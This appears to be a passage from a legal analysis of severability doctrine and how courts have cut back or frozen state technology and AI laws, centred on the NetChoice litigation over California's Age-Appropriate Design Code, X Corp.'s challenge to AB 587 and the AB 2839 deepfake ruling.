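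The sponsors of the RAISE Act had almost no chance of overriding a veto, which would probably have left New York with no law. California already required the largest developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. The final New York law added a much shorter reporting deadline, a second state that could penalize violations, and an office with power to write rules. It dropped the passed bill's only direct limit on what a developer may release. One of Lapowsky's sources had seen little difference between the governor's first draft and a veto. That was a reasonable view of the draft, but the office and the deadline make it much less reasonable for the final law.

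## The tests courts use to decide what survives

Even federal courts apply a state's own rules to decide whether its statutes are severable. In a 1996 case about Utah's abortion law, the Supreme Court wrote that severability is "of course a matter of state law". The Ninth Circuit followed this rule when it applied California's test to the state's children's design code.

Federal courts have not always followed the rule. Baude (2023), in *Severability First Principles*, notes that the Supreme Court has at times applied federal principles to a state statute. He suggests that federal law, which limits what a federal court may do, requires the court to refuse to apply a provision wherever it conflicts with the Constitution, and only there. State law then determines what else, if anything, stops applying. A federal court that is unsure about the state's rules can ask the state's highest court.

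Dorf (1994), in *Facial Challenges to State and Federal Statutes*, surveyed all fifty states and found that all except Tennessee and Virginia presumed that the valid part of a law survives. He also found that most used much the same two-part test as the federal courts.

### The federal test

The Supreme Court set out the modern severability test in *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987). When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it gave workers who lost their jobs a first claim on vacancies at other airlines, and it let either house of Congress veto the Labor Department's rules for the program. The veto was unconstitutional under an earlier decision, and a group of airlines argued that the hiring program was therefore invalid too.

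The Court disagreed. It presumed that the rest of the law survived unless what remained could not operate as a law or it was evident that Congress would not have enacted it alone. On the second point, Dorf notes, the justices considered how important the veto had been "in the original legislative bargain". Congress had paid the veto little attention, so the hiring program stayed in force.

*Ayotte v. Planned Parenthood* (2006) concerned a New Hampshire law that required doctors to notify a parent 48 hours before performing an abortion on a minor, with no exception for emergencies that threatened the girl's health. Lower courts had blocked the whole law. The Supreme Court sent the case back and told them to consider whether legislators would have preferred the law with such an exception to no law. According to Gans (2008), the lower court had to add the exception to save the statute unless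 legislators would have preferred no law. Severing here would leave the text unchanged but stop the state from enforcing it in some circumstances.

In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court used the same test to strike down an entire statute. A 1992 federal law barred states from authorizing sports betting and barred private operators from running it under state law. The Court held that Congress could not forbid state legislatures to authorize betting. It then struck the ban on private operators, concluding that this ban, standing alone, would create "a scheme sharply different from what Congress contemplated". It also struck a ban on advertising. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, would have kept the bans on private operators and advertising.

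Dorf wrote in 1994 that the Court had never refused to sever solely because Congress would not have passed the rest of the law without the invalid part. But Baude thinks the Court later decided *Murphy* on that question.

### Removing an exception and keeping the ban

In the Supreme Court's *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that trying to reconstruct what an earlier Congress would have wanted "often leads to an analytical dead end". He relied instead on a strong presumption that the rest of a law survives. Only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito joined that part of his opinion, but seven justices agreed with the result.

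In 1991 Congress banned almost all robocalls to cell phones. In 2015 it made an exception for calls made solely to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. Several political groups that wanted to make robocalls sued, and six Supreme Court justices agreed that the law now violated the First Amendment by favoring debt-collection speech over other speech. The groups wanted the Court to strike down the whole ban, but it struck down only the exception, so they still could not make the calls.

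Kavanaugh gave several reasons. The act containing the ban had included a severability clause since 1934. The ban had worked for more than 20 years without the exception, which showed that it could do so again. A court can cure unequal treatment by applying a rule to everyone or to no one, and the justices have generally applied it to everyone.

Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that this was no remedy, because the groups had sued for a right to speak and the Court had instead banned more speech. Debt collectors who were not parties to the case had also lost a right that Congress had expressly given them. Gorsuch would have ordered the government not to enforce the ban against the groups that sued. Kavanaugh replied that other courts would follow that precedent, in effect allowing all robocalls and exposing tens of millions of people to calls that Congress had clearly meant to prohibit.

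A court could treat an AI law the same way. Suppose a state required labels on AI-generated video but exempted news programs. If a political group successfully challenged the exemption, the court might respond by extending the requirement to news programs. The state's argument for extending it would be weaker than in *Barr* if the exemption had been in the bill from the start, because there would be no earlier version of the law without it.

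### California's three requirements

The California Supreme Court explained the state's test in *California Redevelopment Association v. Matosantos* (2011). A court can sever an invalid part only if it is grammatically, functionally and volitionally separable from the rest. This invented clause could fail each requirement:

> A developer shall publish all information about the dangers of its models. A developer may not release a model until the Safety Board has approved it. No city may regulate AI models.

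An invalid part of a law is grammatically separable if a court can remove it as a whole without affecting the wording or coherence of what remains. Suppose a court rules that the state may make companies publish test results but not their opinions about danger. The first sentence covers both in the same words, so the court cannot delete any of them and leave only the valid duty.

Functional separability means that the remainder is complete in itself. If a court struck a separate section creating the Safety Board, the second sentence would still read well, but nobody could give the approval it requires.

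The remainder of a law is volitionally separable if legislators would have adopted it had they foreseen the ruling. If a court struck the first two sentences, the ban on city rules would still make sense and could operate alone. But legislators who barred city rules because they were imposing state rules would probably not have passed the ban by itself.

The dispute in *Matosantos* was about this last requirement. California's local redevelopment agencies paid for projects in run-down areas out of the growth in property taxes there, about $5 billion a year. In 2011 the legislature passed one bill dissolving the agencies and another that let them continue if their cities or counties made yearly payments, mainly to schools. The payments would have totaled $1.7 billion in the first year. The court held that the payment scheme violated the state constitution.

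An association of the agencies argued that the dissolution bill had to be struck down too, because legislators had treated the bills as a package and wanted to reform redevelopment rather than end it. The court accepted that legislators had preferred both bills to one, but it had to decide whether, knowing that only part would be valid, they "would have preferred that part to nothing". It decided that they would, and the agencies closed. The ruling left the state with something very close to Governor Jerry Brown's original proposal to abolish the agencies, which legislators had rejected in favor of the two-bill compromise.

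This question favors keeping the remainder, since most legislators who vote for a law would rather have a large part of it than none. But it does not guarantee that result. In 1982 the same court refused to save part of San Diego's billboard restrictions because what remained would have been a weaker ordinance than the city had intended.

California courts can also sometimes rewrite a law. In *Kopp v. Fair Political Practices Commission* (1995), the California Supreme Court said that a court may do so if it is confident that the new version closely follows policy choices the legislature clearly made, and that legislators would have preferred the new version to losing the provision. The court declined to rewrite the campaign finance provision in *Kopp*. In *Matosantos*, several of the dissolution bill's deadlines had passed during the litigation, so the court moved them back by four months.

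### New York, Washington, Texas and Colorado

New York's test comes from a 1920 opinion by Judge Benjamin Cardozo, and Washington's also comes from court decisions. Texas and Colorado have put theirs in general statutes on how to interpret laws.

| State | When the rest survives | Weight of a severability clause |
|---|---|---|
| New York | If legislators who had foreseen the ruling would have wanted the rest enforced rather than rejected | Not decisive, but strengthens the case for keeping the rest |
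| Washington | Unless legislators would not have passed one part without the other, or the remainder cannot achieve the law's purpose | Evidence that legislators wanted the rest to survive, which courts can override |
| Texas | If the remaining provisions can take effect without the invalid one | Prevails by statute, as does an inseverability clause |
| Colorado | Unless the remainder depends so closely on the invalid part that legislators would not have enacted it alone, or it is too incomplete to work as they intended | Creates a presumption that legislators would have accepted the remainder |

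The Texas statute also sets a default for laws with neither kind of clause, such as the state's AI act. Under that default, valid provisions survive if they can take effect alone. Texas courts have still considered whether two provisions are so closely connected that legislators would not have passed one without the other. That question would arise if a court struck the AI act's cure section, because the penalty section refers to the cure procedure.

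Because Washington's courts consider a law's purpose, one invalid provision can invalidate the whole law. In 2015 the state's Supreme Court struck down an entire act creating charter schools because its funding was unconstitutional and the schools were not viable without the money. An AI law that relied on a single invalid source of funds, such as a fee on developers, might be at greater risk in Washington than in Texas, although its duties on companies would have a better chance of surviving if they needed no state money.

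### What the clauses are worth

A general severability clause adds less than its wording suggests. The usual California version preserves provisions "that can be given effect without the invalid provision", so it does not help a provision that cannot work without the invalid one. Micheli, who writes about California bill drafting, does not think bills need a severability clause.

A specific severability clause can be much stronger than a general one, which creates only a presumption. In *Matosantos*, the payment bill provided that the dissolution bill would stay in effect if the payment program was struck down. The California Supreme Court treated this as conclusive on what legislators wanted because it addressed the exact question before the court.

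An inseverability clause has the opposite effect. The payment bill also contained one, which said that its other sections would have no force if the payment program was invalid, and the court applied it without further inquiry. The association argued that this clause also cancelled the clause protecting the dissolution bill, since both were in the same act. The court disagreed because the inseverability clause was meant to stop substantive provisions from taking effect, not to cancel other instructions about what would survive.

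Legislators can also use an inseverability clause as a threat. In 2005 Pennsylvania legislators tied a pay rise for judges to a new expense allowance for themselves, so that striking down the allowance would also cancel the rise. The state's Supreme Court struck down the allowance in 2006 but kept the judges' rise. Baude would generally enforce such clauses, even unattractive ones, unless the threatened consequence is itself illegal. He reasons that judges must decide whether a law is constitutional without regard to how the legislature will respond.

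Under Kavanaugh's opinion in *Barr*, federal courts should follow a severability or nonseverability clause "absent extraordinary circumstances". The opinion applied the Communications Act's 1934 severability clause to an exception added 81 years later, because a clause's coverage depends on its wording rather than its date.

The Court had been much less willing to follow a clause in *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016). A 2013 Texas law required abortion clinics to meet surgical-center standards and their doctors to have admitting privileges at a nearby hospital. Its severability clause covered every provision, every word and every application of the law. Texas asked the Court to block the surgical-center rules only where they placed an undue burden on women seeking abortions. The Court struck down both requirements 5–3, relying on an old principle that a legislature may not write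 a law as broadly as possible and leave judges to work out whom it can lawfully cover.

Baude finds this reasoning confused. He argues that a legislature that writes such a clause accepts that the Constitution limits its law and asks judges to identify those limits, which is their job. He does think such a law could be too vague, since people may not be able to tell in advance what it forbids. The decision is also hard to reconcile with the rule that state law governs severability, because Texas's own statute provides that a severability clause prevails.

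*Hellerstedt* is probably a weak precedent now. When the Court overruled its main abortion precedents in 2022, the majority complained that its abortion cases had disregarded ordinary severability rules. But the Court had already used the principle in *Hellerstedt* in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), when it refused to narrow a federal ban on indecent material online. Most challenges to technology laws rely on free speech, so a state that writes a sweeping AI rule should not count on a broad severability clause to save its lawful parts.

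### Legislative intent or simple non-enforcement

These tests reflect a disagreement about what judges do when they sever part of a law. On the traditional view, a court that does so must determine whether legislators would have wanted the rest. Manheim (2016) goes further, arguing that courts should identify every reading of the statute that would cure the defect and then choose the one the legislature would prefer.

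Justice Clarence Thomas rejected the traditional view in *Murphy*, writing that courts cannot remove anything from a statute and have only "the negative power to disregard an unconstitutional enactment" in the case before them. Walsh (2010) and Baude take a similar position. They argue that an invalid provision gives way to the Constitution, and that the rest of the statute remains law because the legislature enacted it, unless another enacted rule, such as an inseverability clause, says otherwise. Walsh argues that the modern doctrine, which its defenders present as a way to save valid provisions, mostly destroys them.

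Baude supports this view with early practice. He examined the twelve known Supreme Court decisions before 1850 that recognized constitutional limits on federal statutes and found that the justices never threw out the rest of the law. The idea that valid provisions might also have to be struck down appeared in state courts around 1850.

Dorf shares some of these doubts but not the whole theory. He treats severability as statutory interpretation and thinks a severability clause should settle what legislators wanted, but he would still require a workable remainder. His example is a law that licenses transport companies and taxes unlicensed ones at 95% of their receipts. If a court strikes the licensing scheme, the tax could technically stand, but it would punish companies for lacking a license they could no longer get.

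Suppose a court has struck the duty to publish and the approval requirement from the invented clause, so that only the ban on city rules remains. A judge looking for legislative intent would probably strike the ban as well, because its purpose was to replace city rules with state ones. A judge following Thomas would keep it because it is valid and no other provision ties it to the rest, which would leave companies with no state or city rules.

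The intent approach gives the better answer here, but only because the bargain is obvious. In a real bill, it might be unclear which side asked for the ban or how many votes depended on it. The approach can also invalidate far more of a law than necessary. In 2012 four justices, including Thomas, would have struck down the whole Affordable Care Act after finding two parts of it unconstitutional. Their ruling would have removed a rule that chain restaurants display nutritional information, because they saw no reason to think Congress would have passed it separately.

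Supporters of striking down that whole act later pointed to its finding that the requirement to buy insurance was "essential". Baude answers that legislators often use such findings to explain why a provision matters, not to tell courts to stop enforcing everything else. In the same finding, Congress also called the requirement essential to an older federal law on employee benefits, and nobody argued that the older law should be struck down too. Baude's reasoning would help California defend the rest of SB 53 if a company ever relied on that law's finding that timely incident reports are "essential".

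The non-enforcement approach has its own difficulty, as *Barr* showed. The robocall ban was lawful without the exception, and the exception would have caused no problem without the ban. Only the combination was unconstitutional, so a rule to disregard the invalid part does not settle which provision to disregard. Thomas and Gorsuch would have disregarded the ban. Baude agrees with their general theory but doubts that it leads to that answer, and he thinks judges in such cases need a further rule for choosing between the two provisions.

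This disagreement matters less for state AI laws than for federal ones. Baude accepts that a state may make legislative intent part of its own law, and California has done so with its volitional requirement. Under his theory, a federal court would have to apply that requirement in a case about a California statute, so the ban on city rules would probably not survive under either view.

Another dispute is over who may ask a court to strike the remaining provisions. Lea (2017) criticizes courts for deciding the future of provisions that the parties were not contesting. Fish (2015) thinks judges should ask whether one provision was conditional on another, and would require someone with standing, meaning a concrete injury, to challenge each provision that might fall. Under that rule, a developer that defeated SB 53's reporting duties would struggle to get the CalCompute consortium struck down,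 because the consortium imposes nothing on it. Fish would also look for such conditions across a state's whole code, which in Texas would include the two older privacy laws that borrow the AI act's definition.

### The "scar tissue" test for vetoes

Courts reviewing item vetoes ask nearly the same question. In 1940 Virginia's highest court held that an item is something a governor can remove from a bill without damaging the surrounding legislation or leaving "scar tissue", a phrase Iowa's courts later adopted. A condition on how an agency may spend its money fails this test because removing it changes the terms on which the legislature granted the money. Wisconsin's test for partial vetoes also borrows from severability but lets governors veto more.

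These tests correspond to California's first two requirements. The third has no real counterpart in veto law, since governors often use partial vetoes to obtain laws that legislators would not have passed. For example, the dispute over the gas tax trigger in Washington's 2021 clean fuels bill was about whether the trigger was a section under the state's veto rules. If a court had instead struck down the trigger as unconstitutional, it would have had to consider whether the Senate would have passed the bill without it.

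Baude argues that a judge who severs an unconstitutional provision does not change the law, because the Constitution made the provision unenforceable before anyone sued. This is his answer to the objection that defeated the federal Line Item Veto Act, which might seem to apply to severing because it too can leave a law that neither house passed in that form.

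## California's children's design code and its cure period

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act regulates online services that people under 18 are likely to use. The legislature passed it unanimously in 2022, to take effect on July 1, 2024. NetChoice sued in December 2022, and federal courts have since issued four rulings on how much of the act California may enforce while the case continues. The second ruling blocked a requirement that companies write reports on risks to children, along with a 90-day cure period that the act offered only to companies that had written their reports. The courts have not yet settled whether the rest of the act can stand without the cure period.

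### What the act requires

Legislators modeled the act on a British code. It covers for-profit businesses above a certain size, such as those with more than $25 million in annual revenue, if children are likely to access their services. Any one of six indicators is enough to show this. They include design elements that appeal to children, such as cartoons, and audience data showing that many children use the service.

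The act's central duty was to write a data protection impact assessment, a report on how a service's handling of data might harm children, before offering a new service. The report had to address eight questions, including whether the design could expose children to harmful content and whether the service had features meant to prolong use. The business then had to make a timed plan to reduce or remove any risk it found before children could use the service. The Attorney General could demand copies of the reports.

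The act's other duties do not depend on the reports. A business must estimate the ages of its child users with reasonable certainty or give all users the protections meant for children. It must give children high privacy settings by default, write its policies in language children can understand, and tell children when someone is tracking them. It must also enforce its own published policies.

The act forbids a business to use a child's personal information in a way it has reason to know is "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. A business generally may not profile children by default, or collect or reuse data beyond what a service needs, unless it shows a compelling reason why this is in "the best interests of children". The act also bans certain uses of dark patterns, which are interfaces that substantially impair users' ability to choose. Design scholars who filed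 a brief in the case gave autoplay on YouTube and "streaks" on Snapchat as possible examples.

Only the Attorney General can sue under the act. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per affected child for each negligent violation and $7,500 for each intentional one. If a business was in substantial compliance with the report duties, the Attorney General had to send it written notice and wait 90 days before suing. The business could avoid a suit by fixing the violation, confirming this in writing and taking steps to prevent a repeat. A business that had neglected its reports did not get this chance to avoid a suit. The state later told the Ninth Circuit that the cure period was meant to encourage companies to assess their risks. The act has no severability clause.

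### How the cure period fell with the reports

Judge Beth Labson Freeman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the entire act on September 18, 2023, in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. She found that every provision NetChoice had challenged would probably fail under the First Amendment, even under the more lenient test for commercial speech. She then held that the valid provisions could not survive alone. Without the reports there could be no cure period, and in her view the state could not enforce the remaining duties as legislators had intended.

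California appealed, and on August 16, 2024, the Ninth Circuit lifted most of the injunction but kept it in place for the reports. It held that the report duty probably violates the First Amendment because it forces companies to give the government their opinions on what might harm children. The judges used an example from the state's own argument, in which a student researching eating disorders for school is then shown more content on the subject. A company could not decide whether this was a risk without first deciding which content about eating disorders is harmful. The court also reasoned that the state was using companies as its censors by requiring them to plan how to reduce the risk.

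The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, under which the state must use the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling goal. It thought California could have encouraged voluntary content filters, taught families to use them and relied on existing criminal laws. The reports' confidentiality did not matter. NetChoice could win this part of its facial challenge because the duty raised the same problem for every business it covered.

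The ruling leaves room for some reporting duties. The court distinguished the design code's reports from a rule under California's general privacy law that makes large companies disclose how many privacy requests they receive, which is purely factual information. It added that a duty to measure and disclose certain other risks "might not create a problem". SB 53's incident reports describe events, so the ruling seems much less of a threat to them. SB 53's summaries of catastrophic risk require more judgment, but about matters such as weapons and accidents rather than what people should be allowed to read.

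The court then applied California's three-part severability test. The cure section and several other provisions referred explicitly to the report duties. The court held that without those duties, these provisions "no longer make grammatical sense", and it blocked them too. NetChoice had not challenged the cure period under the First Amendment, and its members stood to benefit from it.

The cure period might have survived if the court had left a shorter report requirement in place, because the cure section would still have had one to refer to. Two of the eight report questions, on features that prolong use and on sensitive personal data, had little to do with content, and the court declined to decide whether a report limited to them would be constitutional. In theory, a court could also have struck only the condition about reports and left every business with a right to notice. But that would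 have extended the right to companies that legislators had deliberately left out, and the opinion does not discuss it.

The court disagreed with Judge Freeman about the rest of the act. It saw no reason why a business would need the reports or the cure period to tell children that someone was tracking them. The expert working group that the act created to advise the legislature could also operate without the reports. The court left open whether legislators would have wanted the Attorney General to enforce the act without a cure period.

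### The second injunction and the 2026 ruling

NetChoice went back to Judge Freeman with two new arguments. It claimed that the act's definition of a covered business was itself a restriction on speech, which would make every duty invalid, and that legislators would not have passed the act without the cure period. The state agreed not to enforce the surviving provisions until April 5, 2025, to give her time to decide. On March 13 she accepted both arguments and blocked the whole act again (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). In case the appeals court disagreed, she also found seven individual provisions probably unconstitutional.

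The Ninth Circuit disagreed about the act as a whole. On March 12, 2026, the same three judges ruled that NetChoice had not shown that the coverage definition restricted speech in most of its applications. The state had pointed out that children might use ride-sharing, ticketing or payment services, and that a business could tell from its audience data that it was covered, without examining any content. NetChoice had focused on social media companies and publishers and had not directly addressed those examples.

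The judges nevertheless kept the injunction against the data use limits and the dark patterns ban because the wording was too vague. Connecting a child with an abuser would clearly be detrimental, but the act does not specify whether lost sleep, distraction or hurt feelings would count. The state argued that courts already apply the "best interests" of the child in custody cases. The court replied that a custody judge examines one child's circumstances, while a company would have to decide in advance what was best for all its child users. Under the harm standard, by contrast, a single child's reaction could make a company liable.

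The dark patterns ruling blocked more than NetChoice had asked for. In one sentence, the provision bans using dark patterns to lead children to give up unnecessary data, give up privacy protections, or take detrimental actions. NetChoice told the district court that it was not challenging the first two bans, but both courts blocked the whole provision. DLA Piper's *The Ninth Circuit's Latest CAADCA Ruling* (2026) reads the injunction as covering the ban only where it relies on the detriment standard. The court's order names the whole provision without that limit, though the narrower result would be sensible. If legislators had put the three bans in separate paragraphs, the first two would have been much easier to save.

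The court lifted the injunction against age estimation because a business can avoid estimating ages by protecting everyone, and because the state had evidence of methods that need no extra data. The age provision could still share the report section's defect. It requires age estimates accurate enough for the risks from a company's "data management practices", a phrase the court had read in the report section to include the questions about harmful content. If the phrase has the same meaning in the age provision, estimating ages might require companies to judge content. However, the age provision does not refer to the report section, which suggests that the phrase may have its ordinary meaning. The judges left this question to the district court.

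### Whether legislators would have passed the act without a cure period

The dispute over the rest of the act is now about the third part of California's severability test, which is whether legislators would have preferred the act without a cure period to no act at all. The main evidence comes from the bill's drafts.

The bill went through five versions in 2022, and the first three had no cure period. On August 1, the Senate Appropriations Committee sent the third version to its suspense file, which holds costly bills for a later decision. A new version on August 11 added a 45-day cure period, and the final version on August 22 extended it to 90 days. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, the bill's co-author, highlighted the cure period when she presented the final version for a vote. Judge Freeman concluded that legislators could have passed the act without a 90-day cure period but chose not to.

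The appeals court thought Judge Freeman had read too much into this sequence. The August versions also changed the age estimation and dark patterns provisions, and exempted broadband, telecommunications and physical products. She had described the August 22 version as making no other significant change, which could be true if most of these amendments came on August 11. Even so, as the state argued, NetChoice had not shown that the bill passed because of the longer cure period.

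The appeal court has the better argument. Legislators routinely amend bills before passing them, and if every late addition counted as essential, few laws could survive the loss of one. Sending the bill to the suspense file is also weak evidence about the missing cure period, since the committee uses the file for bills that cost money. Wicks's statement is stronger evidence for NetChoice because legislators heard it just before voting, but it shows only that she considered the cure period a selling point. The unanimous vote, which neither court relied on, could support either side. It suggests that the bill had votes to spare, but the August changes may have helped to produce the unanimity.

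The state relied on the act's opening section, which declares that companies should put children's privacy, safety and well-being first, and that children deserve protection on all the services they are likely to use, not only those aimed at them. A 2022 committee report also explained that existing laws let platforms treat users as adults unless they actually knew otherwise. The Ninth Circuit thought legislators may have passed the act to close that gap, which high default privacy settings would do with or without a cure period. The court said Judge Freeman may have given this evidence too little weight, but did not consider it conclusive.

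NetChoice saw the purpose differently. Another finding in the act directed regulators to look to Britain, whose regulator emphasizes compliance over fines. The cure period was the part of the act closest to this approach.

The act has no severability clause, and NetChoice argued that this created a presumption that one invalid part would invalidate the whole act. The appeal court rejected the argument because the California Supreme Court has repeatedly held that neither the presence nor the absence of such a clause is conclusive. The state therefore lacked the advantage a clause would have given it, but did not face a presumption against severability.

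The two courts differed most in how they treated uncertainty about whether legislators would have adopted the rest of the act on its own. Judge Freeman counted it against the state by asking whether she could "say with confidence" that they would have, while the appeal court counted it against NetChoice by asking whether NetChoice was likely to prove that they would not have. The appeal court's approach fits a preliminary injunction, where the challenger bears the burden. At a final trial, the judge would have to decide what legislators wanted, and Judge Freeman's phrase comes from established severability cases, so NetChoice could still win on the same evidence.

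### What a mistake costs without a cure period

If a game company negligently set its default privacy settings too low for 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $25 million, or $2,500 per child. Under the act as legislators wrote it, a company that had completed its reports could have avoided the penalty by correcting the settings within 90 days of the notice. With the cure period blocked, the state could seek the full amount even if the company fixed the settings on the first day. If the violation were intentional, the maximum would be $75 million. The largest penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which a negligent violation of the design code would reach with 400 children.

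NetChoice argues that removing the cure period creates a different law from the one legislators passed. It says they designed a system to bring companies into compliance, which would become a "punitive, strict liability regime", meaning that a company would be liable even if it was not at fault. The Ninth Circuit replied that the penalties apply to negligent or intentional violations, so the Attorney General would apparently have to prove negligence or intent in court. The state could still pursue compliance by enforcing the act in this way. The court said it could not yet decide the question, partly because neither side had developed these arguments.

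The court's answer on strict liability is convincing, but NetChoice has a reasonable point about the change. A cure period matters most to a company that made an honest but careless mistake, and requiring proof of negligence would not protect that company. The $25 million is a maximum. An Attorney General could still choose to warn companies before suing them, but under the original act, companies that had written their reports had a right to that warning.

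Removing a cure period raises an unusual severability problem because it makes the remaining law harsher. Courts more often have to decide whether legislators would have accepted a weaker law, as with San Diego's billboard ordinance. Legislators who wanted to protect children would probably have preferred partial protection to none, but it is less clear that they would have accepted larger penalties than they had agreed to. The robocall case raised a similar problem, but that ban had already existed for years without its exception, whereas the design code was never law without its cure period.

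The penalty section of Texas's AI act refers to the cure procedure, so losing the cure period could threaten the state's power to fine companies. California's penalties depend on neither the reports nor the cure period, so without the cure period the state can still fine companies, with one less limit on that power.

### What California can enforce now

Both sides presented the 2026 ruling as a victory. *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, called it the court's third rebuke of NetChoice's litigation tactics. NetChoice said the court had agreed that a majority of the act was unconstitutional, and pointed out that five of the six provisions at issue remained blocked. The majority claim is doubtful, because the injunctions clearly cover nine of the act's 18 numbered duties and prohibitions.

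The status of a tenth, the duty to enforce published policies, is unclear. Judge Freeman found it too vague because officials could decide whether a company had followed its own rules on, for example, "respectful language". The state did not appeal that finding. *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (Marmor, 2026) concludes that the duty is still blocked, while Loeb & Loeb's *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age-Appropriate Design Code Are Effective* lists it as enforceable. The wording of the orders supports Loeb & Loeb's reading, because Judge Freeman issued a single injunction against the whole act and the appeal court lifted all of it except the parts covering data use and dark patterns. But the appeal court also said that the policy duty was not at issue, so it probably did not mean to revive it.

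Loeb & Loeb also reports that NetChoice appears to regard the rule on default privacy settings as blocked. The rule lets a business choose a lower setting if it can show this is in children's "best interests", one of the phrases the court found vague. If a court struck only that exception, the rule would become stricter.

There is little sign of a ruling on remand by December 2026. In July, NetChoice's timeline still ended with the March 12 decision. The district court has yet to reconsider age estimation and severability, and NetChoice could ask for a third injunction. The state agreed to hold off on enforcing the act when NetChoice sought the second, so Marmor thinks the act could remain unenforced for some time. The table shows the legal position after the March ruling.

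| Provision | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment reports, plans to reduce risks, and copies for the Attorney General | Blocked | Probably compel speech (2024) |
| 90-day notice and cure period | Blocked | Refers to the report duties (2024) |
| Limits on harmful data use, profiling, and unnecessary collection or reuse of data | Blocked | Too vague (2026) |
| Dark patterns ban | Blocked | Too vague (2026) |
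| Duty to enforce published policies | Disputed | State did not appeal the finding against it, but the 2026 order lifted the wider injunction |
| Age estimation, or child protections for all users | In force | Injunction lifted; district court to reconsider |
| High default privacy settings for children | In force, though NetChoice appears to disagree | Injunction on the whole act lifted |
| Policies in language suited to children, and tools for privacy rights and complaints | In force | Injunction on the whole act lifted |
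| Signals when someone is monitoring a child, and limits on collecting precise location | In force | Injunction on the whole act lifted |
| Limits on reusing data collected to estimate age | In force | Injunction on the whole act lifted |
| Expert working group | Not blocked | Can operate without the reports (2024) |
| Penalties of up to $2,500 or $7,500 per child | In force for the duties that remain | District court to reconsider whether they can stand without the cure period |

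## Other technology and AI laws cut back or frozen in court

Since 2023, companies and content creators have also challenged state laws on content moderation, election deepfakes, social media feeds and AI. Courts have cut single provisions out of some of these laws and rejected others entirely. Colorado agreed not to enforce its AI Act while a lawsuit was pending, and the legislature replaced the act before a court ruled on it.

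### Content moderation reports (AB 587)

California's AB 587, enacted in September 2022, requires social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million to post their terms of service and report to the Attorney General twice a year. As enacted, the law required each report to include the company's current terms, any changes to them and how the company enforced them. The company also had to state whether its terms defined categories of content such as hate speech, extremism, misinformation and foreign political interference, give any definitions and describe its policies on those categories. For each category, it had to provide figures such as how many posts it had flagged and removed and how often users had viewed them. Penalties could reach $15,000 per violation per day.

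X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued in September 2023. The trial judge refused to block the law because he considered the reports factual, since companies only had to describe their existing policies and did not have to adopt any of the categories. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit disagreed about the categories. It held that the law forced companies to reveal their opinions on political questions, such as whether a post about election fraud counts as misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny, as it had to the design code's reports, and California did not argue that the law could pass that test. X could bring a facial challenge because the duty raised the same problem for every covered company, including one that had to report that it had no definition.

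A count of removed posts is a fact, but the requirement to report such figures failed along with the definitions because the law tied them to the same categories. The court noted that laws in Texas and Florida had required companies to disclose moderation standards or general statistics without naming controversial topics. It did not decide whether the similar parts of AB 587 were valid.

It also sent the question of severability back to the trial court, since neither side had briefed it. No court ruled on that question. The two sides settled on February 24, 2025, according to Tech Policy Press. California conceded that the provisions violated the First Amendment, as Courthouse News' *X Corp., California reach agreement in free speech case* (2025) reported. The final judgment, entered in March 2025, permanently bars the state from enforcing them, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

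The settlement left the rest of AB 587 in force, so companies still have to post their terms and report on how they enforce them. Law professor Eric Goldman, in *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, doubts that the state will want to enforce what remains and calls the act "basically a smoldering wreck". Goldman opposes laws of this kind, but his assessment is fair, because the Attorney General can still learn how a company removes posts but not how many it removes or why. Because the case settled, nobody had to show that legislators would have wanted a law this limited.

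### Election deepfakes (AB 2839)

California's AB 2839 restricted digitally created or altered media that a reasonable person would take for a genuine recording. It banned such content if it falsely showed a candidate doing or saying something and was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of election. Similar rules covered election officials and voting machines. Anyone who received the content could sue. Candidates could post deepfakes of themselves, and anyone could post satire, if they labeled the content as manipulated.

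Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the whole law. Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of it in October 2024 but thought one disclosure rule, for audio-only content, might be severable. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Kelly Chang Rickert, another content creator, later joined the case.

In August 2025, Mendez issued a final ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) in the Eastern District of California. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections but found that the law restricted far too much speech. It punished false content that hurt a candidate but not false content that helped one. He also found the law too vague, because a fake video of a candidate promising open borders might win some votes and lose others. He suggested narrower rules, such as a ban on false statements about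 when and where to vote.

AB 2839 had a severability clause, and California asked the judge to save the satire label by striking only the rule on its font size. That rule would have made the text fill the whole screen in many videos. He refused because the remaining law would have made satirists label their work without requiring the same of people who set out to deceive voters. He struck down the audio rule for a similar reason, since it applied only to candidates portraying themselves. What remains after severing must be constitutional, even if it reads well and works on its own. In the robocall case, the Supreme Court had cured unequal treatment by striking an exception, but severing parts of AB 2839 would have created unequal treatment.

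The ruling is final, but it only stops two state officials from enforcing the law against the three plaintiffs. The law's text is still in the Elections Code, and the order does not bind private individuals who might sue under the law. Mendez's reasoning would probably carry weight in such a suit, but the judge would not have to follow it.

Earlier that month, Mendez had also thrown out AB 2655, a companion law aimed at online platforms, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from most liability for what users post. The Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) quotes him saying from the bench that "no parts of the statute are severable because the entire statute is preempted". A conflict with federal law can cover all of a law's duties, while a free speech ruling often affects only some.

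### Social media feeds for minors (SB 976)

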